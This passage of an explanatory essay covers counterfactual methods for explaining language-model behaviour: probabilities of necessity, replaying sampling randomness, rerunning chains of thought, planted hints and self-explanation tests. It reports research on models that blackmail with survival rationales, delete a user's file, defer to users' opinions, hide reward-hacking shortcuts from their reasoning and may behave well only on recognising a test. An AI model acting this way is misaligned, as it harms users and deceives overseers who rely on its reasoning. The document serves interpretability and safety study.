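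The answer to "Would it have said this anyway?" is therefore a probability. We can estimate it by removing the suspected cause, generating many new responses, and counting how often the same thing happens. But the question is usually about a run that has already happened, and the count only describes new ones.

### Two rates and many answers

Suppose a coding agent deletes a customer's file in 70% of runs with a certain instruction in its prompt, and in 50% of runs without it. In one run with the instruction, the agent deleted the file. The probability of necessity is the chance that the agent would not have deleted the file in that run without the instruction.

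Suppose there are 100 equally likely sets of random draws, and each set determines what the agent does with and without the instruction. Seventy sets lead to a deletion with the instruction, and 50 lead to one without it. If c sets lead to a deletion both with and without the instruction, then 70 − c of the 70 deletions with the instruction depended on it, and the probability of necessity is (70 − c)/70.

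As with the blackmail rates in the previous section, the two rates only narrow the answer to a range. c can't be more than 50, and it can't be less than 20, because 70 and 50 add up to 120 and there are only 100 sets.

| How the two outcomes are related | Sets with a deletion both ways | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction never prevents a deletion | 50 | 20/70 = 0.286 |
| The outcomes are independent | 35 | 35/70 = 0.5 |
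| The overlap is as small as possible | 20 | 50/70 = 0.714 |

Tian and Pearl prove the general version. If nothing influences both the condition x and the outcome y, then

$\frac{\max[0,\,P(y|x)-P(y|x')]}{P(y|x)} \;\leq\; PN \;\leq\; \frac{\min[P(y|x),\,P(y'|x')]}{P(y|x)}$

This requirement holds here because the experimenter decides which runs get the instruction. More runs would measure the 70% and the 50% more precisely, but the interval from 0.286 to 0.714 would remain.

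Courts have met the same problem in cases about harmful exposures. Tian and Pearl report that courts have often held someone responsible only if the exposure at least doubled the risk. An exposure that does so must have a probability of necessity of at least one half. The instruction raises the deletion rate by a factor of only 1.4, so it would fail this test, even though its probability of necessity could be as high as 0.714.

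The lowest figure, 0.286, is exact only if the instruction never prevents a deletion. That is a strong assumption, since an instruction to tidy up might lead an agent to delete more files overall but also to check some of them more carefully. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) studies a weaker assumption for inherently random processes, that the condition never lowers the probability of the outcome, whatever the hidden circumstances. This generally gives an interval again, and its lower end in this example would be 0.286.

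One easy mistake is to give a single number instead of the interval. In *WorldKernel*, Rovai (2026) built two causal models, both with rates of 70% and 50%, but with probabilities of necessity of 0.286 and 0.5. Given only the data that the models share, Anthropic's Claude answered 0.40 all five times. That value is possible, but nothing in the data favours it. It is also the probability of sufficiency if the condition never prevents the outcome (20 of the 50 sets with no deletion would gain one), so Claude may have answered a different question.

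### Holding the random draws fixed

With a language model, unlike with a patient, we can replay the same random draws under a different prompt. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) do this in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* by separating the model's calculations from the randomness. For each possible token, their program draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, and adds it to the token's logit. It then picks the token with the highest total. This gives every token the same probability as ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1.

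All the randomness is in those added numbers. Anyone who has kept them can change the prompt or the model, rerun it with the same numbers and get exactly one counterfactual text. If nobody kept them, the original text still narrows down what they could have been, because the chosen token at each position must have had the highest total. Ravfogel and colleagues' program draws a new set of numbers that would have produced the original text and uses those for the rerun. Different sets can lead to different texts, so the answer is again a probability, but about the original run rather than a new one.

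They used this method to check techniques meant to change only one thing about a model. Edits aimed at gender, for example, also changed completions that had nothing to do with gender. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) later used recovered random numbers to control how closely newly generated student writing follows an existing piece.

However, the counterfactual depends on how the sampling program uses its random numbers. Suppose the agent's decision comes down to one token. With the instruction, it writes "delete" with a probability of 70% and "ask" with 30%. Without the instruction, it writes "delete" with 50% and "stop" with 50%. Instead of adding Gumbel numbers, a program can draw one number between 0 and 1 and go down a list of tokens, adding up their probabilities until the total exceeds that number. The order of the list makes no difference to how often each token appears, but it can change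 the counterfactual:

| Sampling scheme | Chance that the same draw gives "delete" both ways | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|
| One number, in the order delete, ask, stop | 50% | 0.286 |
| A Gumbel number for each token | 41% | 0.41 |
| One number, in the order ask, delete, stop | 20% | 0.714 |

In the last row, the agent with the instruction deletes the file if the number is above 0.3, and the agent without it deletes the file if the number is below 0.5. Only numbers between 0.3 and 0.5 lead to a deletion in both cases. The two list orders give the highest and lowest values that the rates allow, but nobody could distinguish the orders by counting outputs.

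Ravfogel and colleagues accept that several schemes are reasonable, but prefer the one using Gumbel numbers because it is simple and matches a long-established model of how people choose between options. That is a fair reason to adopt it as a convention, but it doesn't show that the result holds for a system that samples differently. If a company has kept its sampling code and the random numbers it used, replaying them answers the question for that system. Otherwise, the answer depends partly on the analyst's choice of scheme.

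Replaying the draws is also less informative for long texts. The program matches each random number to a position, so if an edit makes the model write one extra word early on, every later number applies to a different place in the sentence. From then on, the replay is little more connected to the original run than a new run would be.

Fixing the random draws, or always taking the most likely token, doesn't guarantee identical outputs. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result slightly. In double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. A server that processes many users' requests together may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests arrive at once. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks, and the texts diverge from there. A single changed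 answer after a prompt edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit caused the change, unless the original prompt reliably gives the same answer.

### Rerunning from the middle of the reasoning

A rerun doesn't have to start at the beginning. Many models write a chain of thought before they answer, and researchers can keep part of it and let the model continue from there. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, use such reruns to measure how much each sentence affects the final answer:

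1. Cut the reasoning just before the sentence, let the model continue 100 times and record the answers.
2. Do the same with the sentence left in.
3. From the first group, keep only the runs in which the model replaced the sentence with one that has a different meaning, as judged by a program that compares sentences.
4. Measure how far apart the two sets of answers are.

They call the result counterfactual importance. For a sentence $S_i$, with $T_i$ as its replacement, it is

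$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\left[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\right]$

where p(A) is the distribution of answers with the sentence and p(A′) the distribution without it. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. This underestimates the effect of sentences that start a useful line of work, because the model has no chance to do the work. Bogdan and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model reasons that five base-16 digits take four binary digits each, which makes 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is written as 110 in binary, without a leading zero. In the 13th sentence, the model decides to convert the number to decimal first.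 Its chance of reaching the right answer had been falling but jumps at this point, and the older method doesn't detect the jump.

Across 20 chains of thought from a 14-billion-parameter model, sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step affected the answer more than sentences that recalled facts or did arithmetic. This makes sense, because the plan usually determines the arithmetic. But the chains came from only ten maths problems, chosen because the model solved them between 25% and 75% of the time. On problems the model always solves, hardly any sentence could change the answer.

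### Ideas that come back

Deleting a sentence often doesn't remove the idea behind it. The prompt and the earlier reasoning that led to the idea are still there, so the model may express it again a few sentences later. Counterfactual importance would then be low even if the answer depended on the idea, just as removing an attention head may change little because other heads take over.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore measure how persistent an idea is. They cut the reasoning at the sentence and let the model continue. If a similar sentence appears, they cut again at that point, and repeat until the idea stays away. The number of rounds is the sentence's resilience. They also define a stricter version of counterfactual importance, which they call counterfactual++ importance. It keeps only the runs in which nothing similar appears anywhere in the rest of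 the reasoning:

$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{KL}\left[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for every } j \geq i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\right]$

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a blackmail test like those in the previous section. They took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four models and ran 100 continuations per sentence. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove, typically disappearing within one to four rounds. They also mattered less than sentences that planned the blackmail, with a counterfactual++ importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003. For an outcome with two possibilities near 50% each, that corresponds to a shift of about two to four percentage points.

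The result for plans is less surprising given that the stricter measure compares the original run with runs in which no similar plan ever appears. A model that never considers threatening the executive is unlikely to threaten him. Keeping only the runs without a similar plan may also select runs that differ in other ways, such as those in which the model has already settled on another approach.

The result for self-preservation is more informative, because the model can blackmail someone without writing about survival. Macar and colleagues conclude that the sentences about survival look more like justifications added afterwards than causes of the blackmail. They report that they failed to find an effect, and they don't claim this proves self-preservation plays no role.

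That caution is justified, because every rerun kept the original prompt. That prompt included the company's plan to wipe the model that afternoon and a line like the one whose removal made blackmail much rarer in the test by Hopman and colleagues. A sentence about survival may therefore be unnecessary because the prompt already covers the subject, which would be a case of overdetermination.

The reruns also can't show whether the model has a survival motive that it doesn't write down. They measure how likely blackmail is from a given point in the text, and different internal processes could lead to the same probability. Other kinds of evidence are needed to tell whether the reasons a model writes are its real reasons.

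Another experiment in *Thought Branches* shows that an answer can depend on something in the prompt without depending on any one sentence of the reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer. They chose 40 chains of thought that ended in that answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, pasted in successively longer portions of the reasoning and let the model continue from each. The chance of the wrong answer usually rose gradually over many sentences. The hint had influenced the reasoning a little at a time, so a search for one decisive sentence would often have found nothing.

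### Cutting steps that an answer doesn't need

Reruns might also help shorten reasoning by identifying unnecessary steps. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, start with a chain of thought that leads to the correct answer. They replace one step with an alternative, have a model write the rest several times, and have another model check each result. They keep the original step if the replacement causes enough failures and cut it otherwise.

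Their score is the probability that a step is both necessary and sufficient. The success rates with and without the step usually can't determine this probability, but Yu and colleagues assume that the complete chain always gives the correct answer. If the success rate with the step is 100%, Tian and Pearl's lower and upper limits are equal. For example, if the model still succeeds in 30% of runs without the step, the probability of necessity must be 70%. But in practice, the method only checks whether the chain produced the correct answer. If that chain would succeed in 80% of runs, and the rate without the step is still 30%, the limits on the probability of necessity are 62.5% and 87.5%.

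On grade-school maths problems, the method cut the average chain of thought from 114 tokens to 27 in one setup, while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. The accuracy figure needs some care, because the method uses the correct answer when it decides what to keep. A fairer test is whether a model reasons better on new questions after training on the shortened chains. Yu and colleagues tried this with 1,229 chains. These are the results for a model with 1.5 billion weights:

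| Test | Before training | After training on full chains | After training on shortened chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday reasoning (CommonsenseQA) | 37.6%, 751 tokens | 43.2%, 1,271 tokens | 47.2%, 740 tokens |
| Grade-school maths (GSM-8k) | 77.9%, 332 tokens | 83.4%, 621 tokens | 84.2%, 328 tokens |
| Harder maths (MATH-500) | 76.4%, 1,442 tokens | 81.6%, 1,457 tokens | 78.2%, 912 tokens |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 23.3%, 4,002 tokens | 20.0%, 3,796 tokens | 23.3%, 2,948 tokens |

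Training on the shortened chains gave the shortest reasoning on all four tests, and accuracy never fell below its starting level. On the harder maths problems, though, training on the full chains gave higher accuracy. Some of the steps the method cut may have helped the model learn, even though they weren't necessary for the original answer.

### Steps that look important

Rerunning a model from every sentence is expensive, so it is tempting to read the reasoning and judge which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether language models can do this. They measure a step's importance by its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

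$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$

V(s) is the chance of reaching the original final answer from the text s, and Q(s,a) is that chance after adding step a. In one geometry problem, the model began two steps with text about a possible mistake in its work. The first, about the problem setup in general, didn't change the chance of reaching the original answer. The second, about the coordinates of one point, uncovered a sign error and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

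Du and colleagues ran 50 continuations from each step of responses to 180 maths problems. They counted a step as consequential if it clearly changed the chance of the final answer by more than ten percentage points. In the main test, on responses from a small model, only 1.8% of steps qualified. Language models that only read the reasoning were poor at finding these steps. The best scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed.

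Training helped, but mostly for responses with a wrong final answer. Of the 0.5% of steps that the trained models ranked highest in those responses, 55% to 60% were consequential, close to the maximum achievable, about 61%. In correct responses, the figure was only 8% to 16%, although 72% was achievable. Wrong responses may be easier because the consequential step is often the one that states the wrong answer. In correct responses, the trained models did badly at finding the step where the model worked out the solution, which is presumably the step readers would most like to find.

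Advantage is also different from necessity. Du and colleagues give the example of a strong model that evaluates a logical expression made of "and", "or" and "not", and reaches the right answer when rerun from any point. The model has to work out the value of one part before it can evaluate the whole. That step is logically necessary, because the model might have answered wrongly if it had written something else. But its advantage is zero, because the model was already going to get the right answer before it wrote the step.

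Suppose, for example, that the model writes the correct step in 98% of runs and then always answers correctly. In the other 2%, it writes something else and is right 20% of the time. Its chance of a correct answer before the step is 98.4%, so writing the correct step raises it by only 1.6 percentage points. If we look only at runs where the model wrote something else, as counterfactual importance does, the chance falls to 20%. But on average only two in every 100 reruns would be of that kind, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

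Advantage compares the step with everything the model might have written, including the same step again, while counterfactual importance compares it only with different steps. Du and colleagues argue that an advantage of zero is the right result here, since we learn nothing new from the step about where the model will end up. That is reasonable if the aim is to find turning points, but someone who used advantage to decide which steps to delete could remove one that the answer depends on.

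Sometimes few steps matter because the prompt has largely determined the outcome. Du and colleagues asked a small model to judge 100 personal disputes, with and without a cue about what an expert thought. The share of responses with at least one consequential step was 58% without the cue and only 15% with it.

### Adding one sentence to an agent's reasoning

Inserting a sentence tests something else, which is whether new text could have changed the outcome. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, did this with a model that moved through a small grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They stopped its reasoning at 240 points and added a sentence saying that its second most likely move was the correct one. They then made it choose a move immediately. In 201 cases, the suggested move differed from the one the model had eventually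 made in the original run:

| Probability of the original move before the sentence | Cases in which the model switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Below 70% | 100% |
| 70% to 85% | 92.5% |
| 85% to 95% | 90.0% |
| 95% or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases, so the content of the suggestion mattered. If the allowed variations include a sentence that recommends another move, most of these moves were therefore avoidable, even when the model seemed almost certain. This doesn't show that any sentence in the original reasoning was necessary for the move, or that the model would have written one recommending another move itself.

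These large effects seem to conflict with *Thought Branches*, where handwritten sentences expressing doubt or raising ethical concerns usually did little to reduce blackmail. One likely reason is that Macar and colleagues let the model continue reasoning, so it could ignore the new sentence or return to its earlier plan. Okcu and colleagues made it choose immediately, and their sentence named a specific move. Macar and colleagues got larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail, when they inserted sentences of the same kind that the model itself had generated at that point. A small effect from a handwritten sentence may therefore show only that the sentence didn't fit the text around it.

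Okcu and colleagues also tried to redirect the model by editing its activations near the end of the reasoning. They chose a place where the activations predicted how firmly the model had settled on a move. Pushing those activations towards another move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push of the same size. Even replacing all the activations in one layer over the last 12 tokens of the reasoning with those from another decision produced that decision's move in at most 20.8% of cases. In the experiments with added text, one sentence could redirect the agent, but by editing activations the researchers did not find the internal process that turns the sentence into a move.

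## Explanations given by the model or read from its activations

The easiest way to find out why a model did something is to ask it. Most chatbots will reply with a plausible reason, and a model that writes a chain of thought may have given one already. Some tools also read a network's activations and describe them in words. Either source might produce a sentence such as "The model got the range wrong because of the parameter names". That sentence contains a necessity claim, because it implies that the model would have got the range right with other names. Anyone who can run the model can test this by changing the names.

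### Judging an explanation by what it predicts

An explanation has counterfactual simulatability if it helps someone predict what the model would do with changed inputs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure this in four steps:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A second model, the predictor, sees the question, the answer and a slightly changed question. It predicts how the first model will answer the changed one.
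3. The predictor makes the prediction again, this time with the explanation.
4. The first model answers the changed question, which shows whether the predictions were right.

Their score, the normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$NSG = \frac{Acc_{with} - Acc_{without}}{1 - Acc_{without}}$

Here Acc is the predictor's accuracy with or without the explanation. If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 points of error, so the score is 30%. A score of zero means the explanation didn't help, and a negative score means it misled the predictor.

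The score is an average over the changed questions that the researchers chose. A high score shows that a model's explanations are usually informative about such changes, but not that the model would have answered differently without a feature named in a particular explanation.

### Planted hints

An older test checks one necessity claim at a time. Researchers add a hint to a question, such as the user's own guess, and compare the model's answers with and without it. If removing the hint changes the answer, the hint was a but-for condition, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Miles Turpin and colleagues popularized this kind of test in 2023. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) says their main finding was that models interpreted the evidence selectively to reach conclusions that seemed fixed in advance.

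Models are often bad at recognising the effect of a hint, even when asked directly. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions on which the hint changed its answer about half the time. Before any special training, the model predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases.

An explanation that mentions the hint can also be wrong, because the model might have given the same answer without it. Karvonen and colleagues collected 300 cases in which Qwen3-8B judged a personal dispute and agreed with an opinion the user had stated. The opinion had clearly changed the likely verdict in 150 of them and made little or no difference in the other 150. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to explain the verdicts, and it attributed essentially all of them to the user's opinion. It never missed a case where the opinion mattered,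 but its explanations were no better than chance at distinguishing those cases from the others.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of self-explanations should not treat a single run as definitive, because both the answer and the explanation can vary randomly between runs. To account for this variation, Karvonen and colleagues sampled ten answers with each hint and ten without it.

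The main limitation of hint tests is that the researchers already know the cause, because they planted it. Mayne and colleagues add that newer models are less easily swayed by hints, which leaves fewer cases to study.

### Finding causes that nobody planted

CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), the system that Karvonen and colleagues built, looks for odd behaviour in ordinary use and then investigates its causes. It has four steps:

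1. **Sample.** Run a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. **Screen.** Have an investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes-or-no question that another model will use to decide whether each response shows the behaviour.
3. **Investigate.** Have the investigator edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collect new responses to each version and measure how often the behaviour occurs.
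4. **Verify.** Have a separate judge score how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and discard the weak ones.

In one case, a user asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by its first number, rounds down and adds its second number, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma described the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. The investigator tried these edits, among others:

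| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename both parameters, to "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename only "max", to "a" | 17% |
| Rename only "min", to "offset" | 7% |
| Rename both, to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Add a comment explaining what the parameters do | 73% |
| Show the function without the surrounding program | 93% |

Renaming both parameters to "a" and "b" cut the errors from 26 to 1. If these rates are exact, at least 25 of the 26 errors (96%) depended on the original names. Changing either name alone also removed most of the errors, so each name was a but-for condition in most of the runs that went wrong. These results depend on the replacements being neutral. With "upper" and "lower", which also suggest the ends of a range, the lower limit on the share of errors that depended on the original names falls from 96% to about 34%.

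The last two edits changed the text without removing most of the errors, so they serve a similar purpose to a paraphrase baseline.

### Turning experiments into test questions

Karvonen and colleagues turn the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out anything in between. This gap makes random variation less likely to produce a wrong label.

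As with other comparisons of rates, these labels give only partial information about single runs. If an edit lowers the rate by 50 points or more, at least half of the runs with the behaviour depended on what the edit removed. A false label doesn't show that the edited feature played no part, because the behaviour may have been overdetermined.

Karvonen and colleagues also filtered out claims with vague mechanisms, edits that changed several things at once and results that did not reproduce. This reduced the claims about Gemma from 4,433 to 1,294. Their main conclusions were the same without the filters.

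### Three tools that read activations

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three kinds of tool. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of an activation. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into features, each with a short label. A predictor read the conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. Before giving its estimate, it could use one of the tools up to five times.

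The table gives each predictor's AUC for ranking true claims above false ones (guessing scores 0.5):

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the conversation, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B and for a version of it that wrote out its reasoning.

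The tools' outputs usually described both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but not how the two were related. Karvonen and colleagues checked the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for 479 claims in which the edit changed the behaviour. The descriptions that the predictor requested included a statement that the feature caused the behaviour for only three of these claims (0.6%). Weaker clues were common, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the conversation.

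One example shows how a description can mislead. A user asked about the goals that streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. Changing that default stopped Gemma from choosing "xqc", so the default was the cause. But xQc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen a well-known name and that changing the default would make no difference. The descriptions showed what information was active near the choice. This is evidence of association, so the predictor had to guess the effect of an intervention.

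The test excluded activation patching and every other intervention, because a predictor allowed to edit the prompt or overwrite activations could approximate the experiment instead of predicting its result. The findings therefore aren't evidence against methods that intervene inside the network. They also don't show whether the activations lack the causal information or the tools fail to extract it.

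Tools of this kind helped in earlier tests, where researchers had trained a model to hide a secret word or an odd goal. The activations in those tests often contained something conspicuous that was absent from the prompt, but in the randomNum case the cause was two ordinary words in the prompt.

Some researchers defend such tools as a source of ideas that other methods can test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They gave two older Claude models a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The tools may therefore often suggest causes that an investigator would have considered anyway, though four cases are too few to settle this.

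### Asking for the nearest counterfactual

A model could also explain itself by stating what would have changed its answer, such as "I would have predicted a low risk of heart disease if the patient's blood pressure had been 110". Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested this with seven models on simplified data about incomes, house prices and heart disease. Each dataset had fewer than 2,000 cases, covering every combination of values for two to four features, so the researchers could get a model's prediction for every case and find the nearest case with a different answer.

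When simply asked for a counterfactual, the models nearly always gave one that changed the prediction, but it was usually much further from the original input than necessary. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. That house has four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, so the counterfactual is true but explains very little.

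When asked for the smallest change that would alter the prediction, the models usually changed too little. On the income data, the share of counterfactuals that changed the prediction fell from 97% to 36%. Across all datasets, the models found a nearest counterfactual only 15% of the time. A user who trusted the other counterfactuals would often believe a false but-for claim, because the model would have given the same answer after the suggested change.

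Random variation doesn't explain most of these failures. The researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for one model, and 91% of its failed counterfactuals still failed under every wording. In the 30 chains of thought they read from a DeepSeek model, the model never tried to predict its own answers and instead reasoned about an outside model whose decisions it could not check. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

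All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. An earlier study, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), found that the reliability of such explanations varied widely between models and datasets.

### Imprecise explanations can still be informative

The 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion. They tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions. In most of the data, the two questions in a pair described real cases that differed in one or two features. Every model's explanations helped on average, removing between 11% and 37% of the predictor's errors.

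The two findings are compatible because the tasks are different. Giving the nearest counterfactual requires a model to locate the exact point where its answer changes, while helping a predictor only requires it to name features that matter and the direction in which they push the answer. For example, "I weighed her age and blood pressure heavily" may help to predict the model's answer in the next case even if the model cannot identify how far her blood pressure would have to fall to change its answer in this one.

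Some explanations were badly misleading. In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors gave the wrong answer after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It chose not to swerve, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The pedestrians' sex was therefore a but-for condition of its choice, but the explanation gave a different reason.

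Karvonen and colleagues found that two Qwen models' ordinary explanations did not help predictors with the behaviours that CHIVE discovered. After the models were trained on the investigators' explanations, their new explanations helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones, because they were specific and confident but often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the type of task may explain why their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues, whose models explained yes-or-no decisions about a short list of features. CHIVE deals with mistakes and oddities in open-ended conversations.

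### Training a model to predict its own changes

Karvonen and colleagues had more success training models to answer a simpler question. After a conversation, the model read a claim about an edit and answered yes or no to whether the edit would change its behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000 such claims each. Both models improved on claims from new investigations, including some based on a different source of prompts, and on planted hints, which were not part of the training.

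For the personal disputes, the question was whether removing the user's opinion would change the verdict:

| Model | Said yes when the opinion mattered | Said yes when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 82% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B before training | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 11% | 0% |

Before training, one model always answered yes and the other always answered no, so neither model's answers were informative. After training, the larger model still missed most of the cases, although its answer probabilities separated the two groups much better than its yes-or-no answers did.

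On new investigations, both trained models were about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations without special training. The trained models could have learned how such models generally respond to edits, without using information about their own internal processes.

### Whether a model knows itself better than others do

A model has privileged access if it can use information about its own internal processes that is unavailable to someone who sees only its inputs and outputs. This matters because, without it, a model's explanation of its own behaviour is just another observer's guess. The usual test is to train two models on the same data about one of them and see whether that model predicts its own behaviour better than the other does. Studies disagree:

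| Study | What the explanation had to do | The model itself | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Predict whether and how removing a hint changes Qwen3-8B's answer | 83.4% correct | 58.1% correct |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Predict whether any of many kinds of edit changes a behaviour | No advantage | No disadvantage |
| Mayne and colleagues, 2026 | Help a predictor with changed questions, without extra training | 30% to 36% of errors removed | 28% to 33% of errors removed |

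The first two studies used the same pair of models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, so the choice of models doesn't explain the disagreement. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile or may need more data to appear on a wider range of tasks. Both models must first learn how the target generally behaves. They learn this quickly when there is only one kind of hint, and any inside knowledge can then make a difference. With thousands of unrelated behaviours, both models may still be learning the general patterns when training ends.

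In the third study, the predictors instead used explanations that the other models wrote for the same answer. The model's own explanations were better in all five families, but only by 2 to 4 percentage points. Part of the advantage could come from the model seeing its own chain of thought, although the Gemma models, which did not write one, also had a small advantage.

Li and colleagues found an advantage in two further tasks. When predicting the results of activation patching, Qwen3-8B was right about itself 64% of the time, while Llama was right about Qwen3-8B 54% of the time. When describing what internal features of Llama-3.1-8B represent, the earlier Llama-3-8B did as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself, and both did better than the unrelated Qwen3-8B. The advantage may therefore come from having activations similar to those of the model being explained, as a close relative does.

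*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) summarises another study with a negative result, in which models predicted their own sampling temperature no better than they predicted other models'. The evidence for privileged access is therefore strongest for narrow tasks, and even there it comes mostly from models trained on thousands of examples whose answers the researchers had already measured. Li and colleagues themselves recommend checking such explanations against direct experiments when the stakes are high.

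### Training changes what a model writes about its reasons

A chain of thought can omit a but-for condition even if nobody has trained the model to hide anything. Karvonen and colleagues prompted Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first on the list, in all 30 responses, and its reasoning described the show as a big hit. When they moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it only 4 times. The show's position was therefore a but-for condition in most of the runs, but the reasoning did not mention it. The show's fame may also have mattered.

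Hase and Potts trained models to write more informative reasoning. They rewarded a chain of thought if it helped a second model predict the answer to a changed question, and had the model rewrite reasoning that failed this test. In one example, a user asked whether eating her husband's donut was wrong and added that she thought it wasn't. The trained model still deferred to her opinion, but it disclosed this by first arguing that eating the donut was wrong and then stating that it would adjust its answer to match her view.

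For planted hints, this training raised a combined measure of detected influence and avoided false alarms by about 35 points. For more varied changes to the questions, the predictor's accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and on some datasets this was because the answers had become more predictable, not because the reasoning was more informative. The training also did little for hints against an answer, such as a note marking it as incorrect, where the measure rose from 53% to 57%. For hints in favour of an answer, it rose from 34% to 72%. Good results on one kind of planted cause may therefore be weak evidence of good results on others.

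Training can also make reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended) to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026), the model used words associated with shortcuts 61% less often by the end of training, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

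If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, while the number the model discussed fell by only about a tenth. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the omissions. The penalised run was small and not part of any released model, but it shows why a reason's absence from a chain of thought is weak evidence that the reason played no part. Google gives this as a reason for not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

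### When no prompt edit can check the explanation

All these studies depend on being able to make the suggested change and see what happens. Anyone who can do this could run the experiment instead of asking for an explanation. Explanations would be most useful where no clean experiment exists, but they are also hardest to check there.

Suppose a model behaves well in a safety test, and its developers suspect that it did so only because it recognised the test, although it never wrote this down. The necessity claim is that it would have behaved worse if it had believed the situation was real. To test this by editing the prompt, the developers would have to remove every sign that the situation was artificial and change nothing else. But those signs might include the company's name, the convenient timing of an email and the conflict that the test was designed to create, and changing the conflict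 would change the task. Adding a sentence to say that the situation is real might make the model more suspicious, or more careful because the consequences now seem serious. If its behaviour changed, the developers would not know which of these effects had caused the change.

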